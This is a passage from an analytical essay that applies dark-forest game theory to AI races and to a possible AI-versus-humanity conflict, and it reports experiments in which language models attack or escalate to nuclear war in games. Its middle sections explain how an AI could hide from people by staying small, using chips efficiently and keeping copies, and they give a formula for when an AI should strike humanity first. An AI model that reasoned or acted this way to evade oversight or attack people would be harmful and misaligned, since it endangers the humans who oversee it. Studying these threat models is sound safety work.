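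A small lag offers much less protection if progress speeds up, which could happen if AIs took over AI research. If the follower stayed 4.4 months behind while progress became four times as fast, the leader could handle tasks nearly ten times as long as the follower could. If progress became twelve and a half times as fast, the tasks would be about a thousand times as long. Suppose a rival would reach the point where AIs take over AI research three months after the leader. If getting from that point to superintelligence took six months, the rival would start when the leader was halfway through. If it took one month, the leader would finish two months before the rival started.

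The premise of a technological explosion is most plausible between AI and humanity, since two AIs or two states might advance at nearly the same speed. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow more than 400-fold in four years, while human abilities would hardly change. The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into the power to win a war, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth. But unlike Luo Ji, people can watch this rival grow and have some control over how fast it does.

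### What can an AI hide?

A large AI project is easy to see from outside. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts, along with cooling equipment, power lines and a very big building. How capable the model is is harder to judge from outside, because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the measured scores earlier with private models.

An AI that wanted to hide from people would have to stay small. If it ran secretly on 100 chips, it would use about as much electricity as eighty American homes, which might go unnoticed in a busy data center. To become much more powerful, it would need more chips, and whoever pays for them might notice. It could also make better use of the chips it had, which would be much harder to detect.

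Being found can also be less dangerous for an AI than for one of Liu's civilizations. A hunter that finds a civilization's home world knows where to aim, but someone who finds an AI's data center doesn't know whether the AI has copies elsewhere, so the AI may survive an attack on it. In Ou's formula for hiding, this lowers the extra danger that comes with detection and so weakens the reason to hide.

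Hiding also has disadvantages. A company that never released its models would have nothing to sell, and people who discovered that an AI had been hiding would have more reason to fear it. Humanity can't hide from an AI that reads the internet.

### Would a strike work?

Nobody has a good estimate of *q*, the chance that a strike succeeds, for any of the three pairs. The estimates in the debate about sabotage between states are judgments. Between AIs, *q* depends on how well the attacker can break into the victim's systems, how soon the victim notices, and how many copies of the victim exist. Some AIs may be impossible to destroy. For example, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public since November 4, 2026, and an attacker could never be sure it had erased every downloaded copy.

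Exercises in which one AI attacks a network that another defends would provide some evidence. But the results would apply only to the two versions tested, and developers might replace both within months.

Not knowing *q*, the chance that a strike succeeds, can make a first strike more attractive. Leaving launch costs aside, an AI that is certain *q* is 50 percent should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 50 percent likely. If it instead treats every value of *q* from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the threshold falls to 33 percent. This is because a striker is in most danger when *q* is about 50 percent. If *q* is very low, retaliation rarely works, and if *q* is very high, the first strike rarely fails. The threshold falls only if both sides have the same unknown chance of success. If their chances are unrelated, it goes back to 50 percent.

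A strike against humanity would also have to leave the AI able to survive. For now, AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. Let *c* be the chance that a striker that wins soon dies anyway for lack of such help. Leaving out launch costs, the threshold becomes

*r* > 1 − *q* + *c*

where *r* is once again the chance that the other side attacks. If *q* is 70 percent and *c* is 30 percent, the AI should strike only if it thinks a human attack is more than 60 percent likely, instead of 30 percent. Automation would bring *c* down. In Ou's simulation, strong civilizations attacked weak ones, which could hardly hit back, and an AI that no longer needed people might be in the same position.

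People considering a first strike on AI would face the opposite problem. They could switch off the data centers they controlled, but they might not find every copy of the AI, and they would lose the services they depended on. Their best chance would probably come early, when there were fewer copies and people relied on them less. That gives people a preventive motive like the one Luo Ji describes, but switching off an AI while it is still under human control takes no weapon and can be reversed.

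### What do language models do in conflict games?

Researchers have also put language models into games where several of these premises hold by design. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had models repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. Attacking a peaceful partner was the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing was the worst. Any attack ended the game. In the basic version, two players didn't know how many rounds there would be and couldn't communicate. Other versions added a third player, announced that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let the players send public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times. These are the shares of games that ended in war:

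| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. If both players expect an attack in round ten, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine, and so on back to the start. Several models wrote out this reasoning, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. A race to superintelligence could have the same effect if everyone believed they knew when it would end.

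In the version with messages, all but one of the wars also began in the first round, before either player could read what the other had written. The prospect of communicating, rather than anything the players said, seems to have reduced the attacks. One GPT-5 player proposed announcing any attack a round in advance, which resembles Schelling's remedy of making surprise harder.

Chupilkin's game resembles Liu's forest because a victim can't retaliate later. It is harsher than Ou's model in one way, since even a player with nothing to fear gains more by attacking a peaceful partner than by keeping the peace. The third player could attack but couldn't punish an attacker afterwards, so the game shows little about whether witnesses deter attacks. The outcomes were ranked without numerical values, and a player that assumed a long game had more reason to hold back than one that assumed a short game.

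Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put models in a much more complex crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The computer occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

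At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini deliberately chose it in a scenario about fear of a first strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats didn't help much, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

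Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used far more force. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated the danger. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. In the scenarios about a shift in power, the models always gave preventive reasons for acting, such as the need to act before the balance changed. The instructions had told at least one side that its opportunity might not come again, so this may show little more than that models follow their instructions.

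In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a nuclear state on how far to escalate in a crisis. Experts wrote 76 scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Some versions included a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Together, these sentences made nuclear recommendations more common for three of the eight models. If the models valued survival above everything else, one would expect the sentences to affect more of them, although the survival at stake was the state's and not their own.

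*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. A rival trying to predict such a model would learn little from seeing it refrain from attacking once. The models in these experiments are older than those now leading Raschka's ranking, so their rates of attack are a poor guide to what newer ones would do.
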